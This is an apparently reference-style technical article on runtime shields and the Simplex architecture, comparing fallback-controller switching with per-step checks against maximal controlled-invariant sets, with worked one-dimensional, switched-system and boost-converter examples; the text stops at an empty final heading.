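# Controlled-invariant sets as runtime shields: switching a learned policy to a verified fallback controller

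## What a shield is and which sets of states make it safe

A shield is a software component that checks each command a controller sends to a machine before the machine carries it out. If the machine could still stay safe after the command, the shield lets the command pass; otherwise, it substitutes a different one. Engineers build shields mainly for learned policies (controllers obtained by machine learning, such as neural networks trained by trial and error). A learned policy often performs better than a hand-designed controller, but it comes without a proof that it will keep the machine out of dangerous states, and such a proof is usually infeasible for a large network. A simple controller, such as one that only brakes, is far easier to verify but far worse at the task. With a shield, the machine can run on the learned policy most of the time and still have a safety proof.

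The set of states that the shield treats as acceptable determines how much freedom the learned policy has. A designer can use the states that the simple verified controller can handle, or work out all the states from which at least one sequence of commands would keep the machine safe. The second set can be much larger. The difference matters most when the verified controller is weak, because a shield that relies on it alone must overrule the learned policy in many states that are not dangerous.

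### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller, a verified fallback and a decision module that switches between them. Control engineers introduced it to upgrade the software of a running plant without endangering the plant. Lui Sha explained the reasoning in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treated Simplex as a general technique for combining an algorithm that provides safety with one that provides features.

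Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify Bubble Sort, which is slow, but can't verify a much faster, complicated algorithm. They can still use the fast algorithm if a small verified component restricts it to rearranging the list and then checks that the result is in order. A timer guards against the fast algorithm never finishing. If anything goes wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

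Unlike a sorted list, a command to a physical system may be impossible to check for correctness. Sha proposed checking the resulting state instead, so that the system may execute a command of unknown quality as long as that state stays within the stability margin. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is complex and specific to that aircraft. Its secondary controller builds on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay inside the envelope in which the secondary controller is stable.

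In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) define a fallback controller's recoverable region as the set of states from which the fallback, once engaged, keeps the system safe forever. The fallback guarantees safety only if it takes over inside this region, so the decision module hands over control whenever the system is about to leave it. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex assume a verified fallback and correct switching logic. When engineers do verify them, accumulated approximation errors tend to make the proven region smaller than the true one, and the fallback then takes over more often than safety requires.

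### Shields

Shields originated in hardware design, where Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed them in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for digital circuits that are too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The full controller may depend on sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but only a few properties are critical: both roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a phase before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that enforces these properties can be small because building it does not involve the rest of the design. Bloem and colleagues required the shield to be correct and also to interfere as little as possible, so that the circuit keeps its other useful behaviour. Correctness alone would not ensure this, since a shield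 that always showed red to everyone would satisfy all the critical properties.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces an action only if the action is unsafe. A shield placed after the agent also works with a policy that has finished learning, and the policy doesn't need to be modified.

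One of their examples, a water tank, shows why a shield has to account for what could happen next. The tank has a capacity of 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still within the limits, but three seconds of full inflow without any outflow would add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit. The shield therefore has to exclude both the states in which an accident has happened and every state from which an accident has become unavoidable.

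### Controlled-invariant sets

The states that remain are easiest to define for a sampled switched system. *Control of Sampled Switched Systems using Invariance Analysis* (Fribourg, 2013) defines this as a system that has finitely many modes, each with its own differential equation, and can change mode only at multiples of a fixed sampling period $\tau$. In a power converter, the modes may correspond to a switch being open or closed. A switching rule picks the mode at each sampling instant based on the current state. Sometimes the rule instead picks a pattern, a finite sequence of modes applied in order. Any plant under digital control is a sampled switched system if the control signal can take only finitely many values.

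We write $F_p(x)$ for the state that the system reaches after one period if it starts in $x$ and follows mode $p$. For modes of the form $\dot{x} = A_p x + b_p$, this is $F_p(x) = C_p x + d_p$ with $C_p = e^{A_p \tau}$ and a constant vector $d_p$. Sampling turns a continuous process into a sequence of steps, but a path can be safe at two consecutive sampling instants and unsafe in between, so a designer has to ensure safety between instants separately.

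Let $S$ be the safe set, meaning the states that the designer allows. For any set $W$, the operator Pre gives the states that some mode sends into $W$:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(W) = \{x : F_p(x) \in W \text{ for at least one mode } p\}.$$

A set $W$ is controlled-invariant if $W \subseteq \mathrm{Pre}(W)$, meaning that every state in $W$ has at least one mode that keeps the next state in $W$. A switching rule that always picks such a mode keeps the system in $W$ forever. The union of controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant, because each state can use the mode that worked in its original set. The union of all controlled-invariant sets inside $S$ is therefore the largest one, called the maximal controlled-invariant set and written $K$ here. No switching rule can keep the system safe forever from a state outside $K$.

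Fribourg gives a fixed-point algorithm for $K$, which goes back to Ramadge and Wonham's work on the control of discrete systems. It starts from the safe set and repeatedly keeps the states that have a successor in the current set:

$$W_0 = S, \qquad W_{k+1} = W_k \cap \mathrm{Pre}(W_k).$$

After $k$ passes, $W_k$ contains exactly the states from which some choice of modes keeps the system safe for the next $k$ steps. The algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing. The final set satisfies $W \subseteq \mathrm{Pre}(W)$, so it is controlled-invariant. It is also the largest controlled-invariant subset of $S$, because every state in any such subset has a successor in that subset, so no pass removes it.

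Alshiekh and colleagues explain planning ahead with a car that approaches a cliff, which also makes a small worked example. Let the distance to the edge be a whole number from 1 to 10 and the speed 0, 1, 2 or 3 units per step. In each step the car either holds its speed or brakes by one unit, then moves forward by its new speed. All states with a distance of at least 1 are safe. The table gives the smallest distance that the algorithm keeps for each speed.

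| Speed | Safe set | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Pass 2 removes the state with speed 3 and distance 3. The car can survive one more step from there by braking, but that takes it to speed 2 and distance 1, and it then goes over the edge whatever it does. Pass 3 changes nothing, so the computation ends with 36 of the 40 safe states left.

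The algorithm always ends on a finite system. Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so a safe set of $N$ states needs at most $N+1$ passes. There is no such bound on a continuous state space. For example, if the only mode doubles the state in every period and the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, the first pass leaves the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, the next leaves the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and so on. The maximal controlled-invariant set is the single point 0, which no finite number of passes reaches. Stopping early gives a set $W_k$ that guarantees only $k$ safe steps and may contain states from which a later violation is certain.

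Designers can avoid this problem in two ways. In the indirect method, they replace the continuous system with a finite abstraction such as a grid, synthesise a switching rule for it, and translate that rule back to the continuous system. In the direct method, they compute with sets in the continuous state space and look for a controlled-invariant set that need not be the largest.

The largest set is preferable because it gives the learned policy the most freedom. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) makes this precise by defining a safety controller that assigns each state a set of allowed modes. One controller is more permissive than another if, in every state, it allows every mode the other allows. There is exactly one most permissive safety controller. In a state of $K$ it allows exactly the modes that lead back into $K$, and outside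 $K$ it allows none.

Disturbances change only the definition of Pre. In the water tank, the controller can't influence the outflow, so an action counts only if it leads into the current set for every possible outflow. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game between the controller and its environment, which for the tank has 602 states. They also prove that the shield interferes minimally, meaning that whenever it blocks an action, there is an environment consistent with the model in which that action carries a non-zero probability of a later violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. Both this result and the safety guarantee depend on the model, so the proof no longer applies if the real tank fills faster than the model allows.

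### Two decision rules

Suppose the system is in state $x$ and the learned policy proposes mode $p$. Under the fallback rule, the shield accepts $p$ if $F_p(x)$ lies in the recoverable region $R$ of the fallback controller, and otherwise hands control to the fallback. Under the per-step rule, it accepts $p$ if $F_p(x)$ lies in a chosen controlled-invariant set $V$ inside $S$, and otherwise applies any mode that leads into $V$. The per-step rule needs no separate fallback controller, because from every state in $V$ some mode keeps the system in $V$.

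Both rules are safe because, if the state is in the relevant set, an accepted mode keeps it there by definition, and so does the replacement for a refused mode. This argument requires the system to start inside the set and the shield to act before the state leaves. A fallback's invariant set is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control, and the recoverable region is the largest such set. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) call it a critical requisite that the state lie in the fallback's invariant set when the switch occurs, and they use that set as the boundary for switching.

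In practice a shield can apply the fallback rule without storing $R$. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that test a proposal by simulation. In one, model predictive shielding, the shield simulates the learned policy for one update interval and then the fallback for a fixed time. It accepts the proposal if the simulated path stays safe throughout and ends in a small set in which the fallback is known to keep the system forever. Simulating the fallback for longer certifies more states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the same construction and allows any form of fallback, even a black box.

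The recoverable region $R$ always lies inside the maximal controlled-invariant set. To see this, let $\kappa(x)$ be the mode the fallback picks in state $x$, and take any $x$ in $R$.

1. The state $x$ is safe, so $R \subseteq S$.
2. The fallback keeps the system safe for ever from $x$, and therefore also from the next state $F_{\kappa(x)}(x)$, which must then lie in $R$ as well.
3. Every state of $R$ thus has a mode that leads back into $R$, which means $R \subseteq \mathrm{Pre}(R)$.
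4. So $R$ is a controlled-invariant subset of $S$, and $K$ contains all of these. Hence $R \subseteq K$.

Kim and colleagues state the corresponding theorem for continuous time, where the set of states from which a backup policy can recover is again controlled-invariant. The per-step rule with $V = K$ therefore accepts everything the fallback rule accepts, and possibly more.

This conclusion holds under two conditions. First, the fallback must choose among the same modes and at the same instants as the shield, because a fallback with an emergency brake missing from the list of modes could recover from states outside $K$. Second, $V$ must equal $K$ or at least contain $R$. A designer who has computed only a small controlled-invariant set may end up with a stricter shield than the fallback would have given. The designer can fix this by using $R \cup V$, since unions preserve controlled invariance.

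The two rules can also coincide, as in the cliff example, where a fallback that always brakes recovers every state of $K$. They differ when different states require different manoeuvres. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compares a fallback that stops a vehicle with two that swerve to opposite sides, and finds that each certifies only the states that suit its manoeuvre. Replacing the stopping fallback with a swerving one adds some states and loses others.

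Some designs fall between a single fixed manoeuvre and a free choice at every step. *CESAR* (2023) starts from $I^0$, the set of states in which holding some single action forever is safe. It then adds the states from which the fallback can reach $I^0$ after at most $n$ further decisions, which gives a growing sequence $I^0 \subseteq I^1 \subseteq I^2 \subseteq \cdots$. Every set in this sequence is safe to use, so a designer can stop at any point, whereas the fixed-point algorithm approaches $K$ from outside and yields a usable set only when it finishes.

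The main argument for the fallback rule is that it needs less computation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a supervisor which verifies one safe trajectory at a time does not have to compute the maximal invariant set. In 2013, Fribourg put the limit for synthesizing that set at seven state variables, and Kim and colleagues still describe reachability analysis, the rigorous way to obtain it, as too slow to run in real time for nonlinear systems with many variables. Simulating one fallback takes little computation even in systems of that size. The per-step rule is therefore most attractive when the state has few dimensions and the fallback is poor.

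### Runtime guards in 2026

Interest in such guards has grown with foundation models, large general-purpose models that now also interpret camera images and plan actions for vehicles, drones and robots. In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues published a research agenda for these systems, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They consider full verification of a general-purpose model technically remote and argue that safe deployment should not have to wait for it. They propose combining testing and verification at design time with a separate runtime layer based on the Simplex architecture. The learned controller provides the system's capability, but it controls the physical system only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation hold. The verified fallback controller can be as simple as one that brakes, hovers or limits the speed.

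In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues distinguish switching, which transfers control to the safe controller, from shielding, which rejects or modifies single actions that would leave an admissible region. They list control-invariant conditions among the constraints that can define this region. They suggest shielding for local violations and switching for more serious failures, such as when an assumption behind the safety proof breaks down. They do not test how much either rule restricts a policy.

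*GURU* (2026) extends the pattern from a single control loop to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering and operations, with validated solvers as the verified tier and a rules engine as the decision module. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, find that telecommunication networks still lack a comparable layer. One AI controller may raise throughput while another saves energy on the same equipment, and decisions that are acceptable separately can cause harm together. A controlled-invariant set for one loop does not rule out such conflicts, because its computation assumes that the other loops behave as the model prescribes.

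Both rules also assume that the shield has the correct state $x$. In a power converter, this means measuring a current and a voltage, but a vehicle has to infer the positions of pedestrians from images, using neural networks that make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues warn that if perception misses a pedestrian, all later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false picture of the world. They propose tightening the operating limits when the state is uncertain, but concede that thresholds calibrated by testing are not formal guarantees. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to the perception layer, where learned and verified components cooperate before any controller acts.

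## A one-dimensional example with a weak fallback controller

The difference between the fallback rule and the per-step rule is easy to calculate when the state is a single number. The following system is a made-up example, constructed for this reference so that readers can check every figure by hand. Its state $x$ grows by 20% in each sampling period, and the controller adds a push $u$:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u, \qquad u \in \{-1, -0.4, 0, 0.4, 1\}.$$

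The five values of $u$ are the modes, and the safe set is $|x| \le 8$. The fallback controller is weak because it can use only the three modes with $|u| \le 0.4$. It picks the one that brings the next state closest to zero.

At $x = 2$, growth adds 0.4 and the fallback subtracts 0.4, so the state does not change. Beyond 2, growth exceeds the fallback's push, and the distance from 2 grows by 20% per step. The fallback's invariant set is therefore $[-2, 2]$, which is also its recoverable region. With all five modes, the balance point is $x = 5$, where growth adds 1 and the strongest push subtracts 1, so the maximal controlled-invariant set $K$ is $[-5, 5]$.

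No single mode keeps the system in $K$. The mode $u = -1$ holds the state at 5 but sends −5 to −7. *Discrete-time MPC for switched systems with applications to biomedical problems* (2020) gives an example with three modes, none of which keeps the set invariant by itself.

Suppose the state is 1.5 and the learned policy proposes $u = 1$, which leads to 2.8. The fallback rule rejects this action because the fallback controller could not recover from 2.8. The state would drift to 2.96, then 3.15, and leave the safe set on the twelfth step. The per-step rule accepts the action because 2.8 lies in $K$. If the shield later needs to bring the state back, two steps of $u = -1$ take it to 2.36 and then to about 1.83, which is inside the fallback's set.

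The table shows the largest state in which each rule accepts each mode, if the system starts in that rule's set. The limits are mirrored for negative states.

| Mode | Fallback rule | Per-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 1$ | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| $u = 0.4$ | 1.33 | 3.83 |
| $u = 0$ | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| $u = -0.4$ | 2 | 4.5 |
| $u = -1$ | 2 | 5 |

The difference would hardly affect a policy that keeps the state close to zero, but a policy whose task takes it to $x = 3$ could not do that task under the fallback rule.

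### Growing a set from inside and shrinking one from outside

A designer who doesn't know $K$ can still improve on $[-2, 2]$ by adding every state that some mode sends into it. From 2.5, the mode $u = -1$ leads to 2, so the first step gives $[-2.5, 2.5]$. Repeating this $N$ times gives an interval that reaches up to

$$c_N = 5 - \frac{3}{1.2^N},$$

which is 3.79 after five steps, 4.52 after ten and 4.92 after twenty. As with the growing sets in *CESAR*, the designer can stop at any $N$, here because each new state has a mode that leads into the previous stage, and the new stage contains the previous one. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) makes the same point about sets built up in this way for linear systems.

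Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, call this the inside-out algorithm and derive the formula for a controller that can choose any push up to a limit. The five modes give the same intervals because the ranges of states that neighbouring modes send into $[-2, 2]$ overlap. The starting set matters more with finitely many modes. With a continuous choice of push, the single point 0 is enough to start from, and *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) describes how the sets grown from it approximate the maximal set as closely as desired. With five modes, only five states lead exactly to 0, so the algorithm would produce scattered points instead of an interval.

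Liu and Ozay prove for linear systems that the growing sets approach the maximal one exponentially fast if the starting set is convex and lies strictly inside one of the later sets. Without that condition, growth can stall. For example, if $x_{\text{next}} = 0.5x + w$ with an unknown disturbance $|w| \le 1$ and the safe set is $|x| \le 8$, the interval $[-2, 2]$ is invariant but never grows, because no state outside it is certain to enter it in one step. If the algorithm starts from $[-2.1, 2.1]$ instead, it reaches the whole safe set in six steps.

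The fixed-point algorithm works in the opposite direction. In the main example, its bound starts at 8 and is $5 + 3/1.2^N$ after $N$ passes, so it never reaches 5. After ten passes the set is about $[-5.48, 5.48]$, and a shield that used it would allow 5.4. From 5.4, the state leaves the safe set at the twelfth step even with the strongest push at every step.

*Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) changes the system and the stopping criterion so that shrinking ends with a usable set. In the main example, a margin achieves this. Each pass keeps only the states that some mode sends at least 0.1 inside the current set, and the computation stops when a pass moves the bound by no more than 0.1. It ends after eleven passes with $[-4.97, 4.97]$, which is controlled-invariant. Growing a set from inside for eleven steps reaches only 4.60, but the designer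 could also have used the set from any earlier step.

### Disturbances and model error

Now let an unknown disturbance of size at most $d$ act in every step. The strongest push has to cancel both the growth and the worst disturbance, so the bound of the maximal set falls from 5 to $(1-d)/0.2$. The fallback's bound falls from 2 to $(0.4-d)/0.2$. Each increase of 0.1 in $d$ lowers both bounds by 0.5, which is a larger share of the fallback's smaller bound.

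| Largest disturbance $d$ | Fallback's invariant set | Maximal controlled-invariant set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-5, 5]$ |
| 0.1 | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $[-4.5, 4.5]$ |
| 0.2 | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-4, 4]$ |
| 0.3 | $[-0.5, 0.5]$ | $[-3.5, 3.5]$ |
| 0.4 | none | $[-3, 3]$ |

At $d = 0.4$ the fallback has no invariant interval, so the fallback rule cannot safely start from any state. Choosing among all five modes at every step still keeps the system in $[-3, 3]$.

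The fallback's interval disappears once $d$ exceeds 0.3, although the formula reaches zero only at 0.4. The fallback's modes are 0.4 apart, so even its best choice can leave the next state 0.2 from zero before the disturbance acts. The interval must therefore extend to at least $d + 0.2$, which is impossible when $d$ exceeds 0.3. Liu and Ozay give a similar condition for a continuous push, which would put the limit on $d$ at one third.

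A model error can do more damage than a disturbance the designer allowed for. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.3. The strongest push then balances growth at $1/0.3$, or about 3.33, but the shield still uses $[-5, 5]$ as its invariant set. At $x = 4$ it applies $u = -1$, and its model predicts a move to 3.8. The state instead moves to 4.2, then 4.46, and leaves the safe set on the eighth step. No other mode would have helped once the state reached 4, because even the strongest push cannot stop growth beyond 3.33.

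The smaller set does not protect against this error if the shield relies on the fallback. With growth of 1.3, the fallback can recover only from states up to 1.33, so a shield that uses $[-2, 2]$ may hand over control at 1.5, where the fallback cannot stop the state from growing.

The designer can instead treat uncertainty in the growth factor as a disturbance. In an interval that reaches up to $c$, an error of 0.1 in the growth factor shifts the next state by at most $0.1c$. Substituting $d = 0.1c$ into $c = (1-d)/0.2$ gives $c = 3.33$, the true limit. A shield that uses this interval and accepts only modes that are safe in the worst case would work for growth factors of both 1.2 and 1.3.

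In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) take this approach for systems with random transitions. They estimate the transition probabilities from samples and build the shield for a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence. In their experiments, a shield built from only the best estimate of each probability could violate safety. Their shield becomes less restrictive as more samples narrow the set.

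A shield that allows for every possible model becomes too cautious when a machine can change a lot, for example when its brakes wear out. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) instead update the shield's model in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*. They trained five policies to steer a simulated vehicle around ten obstacles, with a shield that keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance. They then varied the mass, the braking force and the acceleration force. With the old values in the shield, the vehicle collided, mostly when it was heavier or braked more weakly than those values specified. Entering the new values removed the collisions in every setting they tested. With weaker brakes, the corrected shield intervened more often, because halving the braking force doubles the braking distance. This method requires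 someone to know that the machine has changed and by how much.

### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

A shield that skips these calculations and calls the fallback only when the next step would leave the safe set switches too late. In the main example, with the original growth factor of 1.2, every mode leads to a safe next state from $x = 3$, so this shield would allow any mode the policy proposes. But if the fallback took over at 3, the state would go to 3.2, then 3.44, and pass 8 on the tenth step. A controller with all five modes could still keep the system safe from 3, but not once the state is beyond 5.

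*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with three states. In the initial state, the fallback stays put and the untrusted controller moves to a second state. From there, both controllers lead to the third state, which is unsafe. A shield that checks only one step ahead allows the first move, after which reaching the unsafe state is inevitable. A longer fixed lookahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the chain of states leading to the unsafe one can be longer still.

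Miller and colleagues also show that the fallback rule can be needlessly restrictive. They change one transition so that the untrusted controller returns from the second state to the first. Using the untrusted controller all the time would then be safe, since it just moves back and forth between the two safe states. But the fallback still can't recover from the second state, so the fallback rule never lets the untrusted controller act. The rule is too restrictive in the same way at $x = 1.5$, but there the shield has a strong push of its own. Here the shield needs advance information that the untrusted controller will turn back.

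Their solution is to learn when to switch. They reward a switching rule for every step in which it uses the untrusted controller and penalise it for reaching an unsafe state. For a system with $n$ states, a largest reward per step $r_{\max}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count less, the reward in an unsafe state is

$$p = -\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}.$$

A rule's discounted rewards add up to at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In a deterministic system, if a rule that depends only on the current state leads to an accident, it does so in fewer than $n$ steps, so the penalty exceeds that maximum even after discounting. Miller and colleagues conclude that if the best rule has a non-negative total, it is safe, and no other safe rule earns more.

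The proof covers the exact optimum of a finite system. They trained neural networks, which only approximate the optimum, and replaced $n$ with the number of steps in a training episode. With their discount factor of 0.995, a system of 10,000 states would need a penalty of about $10^{24}$ times the largest reward, while an episode of 400 steps needs about 1,500 times. The evidence that the trained networks are safe therefore comes from tests.

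In those tests, vehicles had to follow a leader without hitting it. The learned rule caused no violations in 100 randomised runs per scenario, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. It used the untrusted controller 65% of the time in a cruise-control scenario and 89% in an aircraft scenario, compared with 20% and 48% for a baseline that computes the reachable states. The baseline did better in two other scenarios, using the untrusted controller 78% of the time against 53% for a vehicle that also had to avoid an obstacle, and 54% against 47% for a fleet of four followers.

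The cruise-control figures are the most relevant here because cruise control is the only scenario where the baseline switched at the fallback's recoverable set. In the other scenarios, that set was too hard to compute, so the baseline used the safe set. Even in cruise control, the baseline violated safety in one of three test set-ups, so some assumption behind the fallback rule's guarantee must have failed.

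### Unions of safe sets and free switching

The maximal set $K$ in the main example is the union of three smaller controlled-invariant sets, $[-5, -2]$, $[-2, 2]$ and $[2, 5]$. The input $u = -0.4$ keeps the state in $[2, 5]$ when it starts between 2 and 4.5, and $u = -1$ does so when it starts between 4.5 and 5. The same argument applies to $[-5, -2]$ by symmetry. A shield that uses $K$ allows moves that a shield using only one of the three sets would not, such as the step from 1.5 to 2.8.

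A union does not make every mode safe in every state, though, even if each mode is stable when used alone. In a second constructed example, mode A takes the state $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$, and mode B takes it to $(0, 2x)$. Applying either mode twice in a row brings any state to $(0, 0)$. Alternating them from $(1, 0)$, starting with mode B, gives $(0, 2)$, $(4, 0)$, $(0, 8)$ and so on, and the state grows without limit.

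Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, attribute such instability to frequent switching, which adds energy faster than the modes can absorb it. The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the system must stay in one mode. Two steps are enough in this example. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a general dwell-time formula for controllers that are each stable. Disturbances aside, each controller must keep the state within $\kappa\rho^t$ times its initial size after $t$ steps, where $\rho < 1$ is the decay rate and $\kappa \ge 1$ allows for a temporary increase. A dwell time longer than $\log\kappa / \log(1/\rho)$ steps then keeps the state bounded. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a predicted minimum average dwell time of 1.30 seconds for a test system and an observed limit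 of about 1.2 seconds.

A bounded state can still leave the safe set, so a dwell time does not replace a shield. A shield that checks each step against a controlled-invariant set is safe without a dwell time. In the second example, let the safe set be the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Mode A alone is safe if $|y| \le 0.5$, and mode B alone is safe if $|x| \le 0.5$. Each region covers half of the square, and their union, which is the maximal controlled-invariant set, covers three quarters. At $(1, 0)$, mode B would lead to $(0, 2)$, which is outside the square, so the shield applies mode A.

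If the machine restricts the order of modes, the shield must also track the machine's position in the sequence. Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers (2017), in *Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems*, consider a number that is multiplied at each step by −2 or 0.25, where −2 must always be followed by 0.25. The system is stable, but no interval around zero is invariant for every permitted sequence, because the next step may double the number's magnitude. They instead use two sets, $[-0.5, 0.5]$ when −2 may come next and $[-1, 1]$ when 0.25 must. Similarly, a shield for a machine with a minimum dwell time must track how long the current mode has been running.

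## A power converter controlled through a finite grid

A boost converter raises a direct-current voltage. Battery-powered devices contain boost converters because their circuits need higher voltages than the battery supplies. The converter has only two state variables and two modes, but its maximal controlled-invariant set $K$ has no simple formula. The indirect method approximates $K$ on a finite grid, where the fixed-point algorithm is certain to stop. But every step on the grid introduces a rounding error, and the designer has to prove that these errors stay small.

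### The converter model

Fribourg, Revol and Soulat (2011), in *Synthesis of Switching Rules for Ensuring Reachability Properties of Sampled Linear Systems*, describe the converter by the current $i$ through its inductor and the voltage $v$ across its capacitor. In mode 1, the source charges the inductor while the capacitor supplies the load alone:

$$x_l \frac{di}{dt} = v_s - r_l\, i, \qquad x_c \frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{v}{r_0+r_c}.$$

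In mode 2, the inductor passes its energy on to the capacitor and the load:

$$x_l \frac{di}{dt} = v_s - \left(r_l + \frac{r_0 r_c}{r_0+r_c}\right) i - \frac{r_0}{r_0+r_c}\, v, \qquad x_c \frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{r_0}{r_0+r_c}\,(i - v).$$

In normalised units, the inductor has inductance $x_l = 3$ and resistance $r_l = 0.05$, the capacitor has capacitance $x_c = 70$ and resistance $r_c = 0.005$, the load is $r_0 = 1$, and the source voltage is $v_s = 1$.

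The voltage rises only in mode 2, and only while $i$ is greater than $v$. If the switch stayed in mode 1 forever, the current would approach 20 and the voltage 0. In mode 2, both would approach about 0.95. A useful safe set contains neither of these points, so any controller that keeps the converter safe must keep switching. A fallback controller that holds the switch in one position has no invariant set inside the safe set. Under the fallback rule, a shield with such a fallback could never let a learned policy act.

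Published results for the converter use different units. Fribourg and colleagues want to keep the current between 3 and 3.4 and the voltage between 1.5 and 1.8, while Girard uses the safe set $[1.1, 1.6] \times [5.4, 5.9]$. Girard's second range cannot be a voltage in the same units as the current, because a voltage above 5.4 would fall in both modes if the current were below 1.6. Both took the model from *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* by Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), which introduced the grid method for switched systems. Fribourg and colleagues mention in a footnote that this earlier paper rescaled the values. Multiplying the voltage by five would fit Girard's range. At a current of 1.35, the middle of Girard's first range, rapid switching holds the voltage at about 1.12, and five times that is 5.6.

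### From the converter to a finite graph

With Girard's procedure for safety problems, the indirect method has four steps.

1. Lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance $\eta$ of some grid point. In two dimensions, this allows a spacing of $\sqrt{2}\,\eta$.
2. For each grid point $q$ and each mode $p$, calculate the next state $F_p(q)$ and round it to the nearest grid point $q'$. The result is a finite graph with one arrow per point and mode.
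3. Shrink the safe set by a margin $\varepsilon$ and run the fixed-point algorithm on the grid points that remain. This gives a set of allowed modes for each grid point.
4. In a real state $x$, allow every mode that step 3 allows in at least one grid point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

The last step is safe only if the real converter stays within $\varepsilon$ of the path on the grid. That bound is not obvious, because each step can add a rounding error of up to $\eta$ and the converter runs for an unlimited number of steps.

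### Why rounding errors do not pile up

The proof relies on incremental stability. A switched system is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories under the same sequence of modes converge to each other, wherever they start. The system need not come to rest. The converter, for example, keeps moving between the rest points of its two modes, but the states of two copies given the same switching commands converge.

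For linear modes, the constant terms cancel when we compare two states, which leaves $F_p(x) - F_p(q) = C_p(x - q)$. Suppose one period in any mode shrinks the distance between two states at least by a factor $\beta < 1$. If $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the grid point $q$, then after one period

$$\lVert F_p(x) - q' \rVert \le \lVert F_p(x) - F_p(q) \rVert + \lVert F_p(q) - q' \rVert \le \beta\varepsilon + \eta.$$

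If $\beta\varepsilon + \eta \le \varepsilon$, the real state is again within $\varepsilon$ of the grid state, and the same argument applies to every later step. This condition is equivalent to $\varepsilon \ge \eta/(1-\beta)$. The right-hand side is the sum $\eta + \beta\eta + \beta^2\eta + \dots$, in which each rounding error shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ every period after it arises.

The one-dimensional example with 20% growth fails this test for every $\varepsilon$, because its $\beta$ is 1.2 and rounding errors grow. The converter passes narrowly, because mode 1 reduces a difference in voltage by only 0.7% over a period of 0.5. Its $\beta$ is therefore at least 0.993, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least 141 times $\eta$, so a precise result needs a very fine grid.

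The factor $\beta$ also depends on how we measure distance. In the unscaled units, two states with the same current and voltages 0.1 apart will differ in current by about 0.34 after 20 time units in mode 2, before the difference fades. The ordinary distance between them grows at first, so it gives no $\beta$ below 1. If we multiply the voltage by five, the ordinary distance shrinks by at least 1.3% per time unit in both modes.

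Fribourg and colleagues say that stability requires each mode's eigenvalues to have negative real parts. That is not enough in general, because fast switching between stable modes can make the system unstable. Girard and colleagues therefore require a common Lyapunov function, which the converter has. This is a single measure of the distance between two states that decreases at some rate $\kappa$ in every mode. For systems that have only a separate measure for each mode, the method still works, but a learned policy must then stay in each mode for a minimum dwell time of more than $\log\mu/\kappa$, where $\mu$ bounds the ratio between the measures.

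The general form of the link between the two systems is an approximate bisimulation, a relation between real states and grid states. Related states are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and whenever one system takes a step, the other can take a step in the same mode so that the new states are also related. Girard and colleagues prove that every incrementally stable switched system with a suitable Lyapunov function has such a grid model for any $\varepsilon$ the designer chooses.

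### A grid that is too coarse

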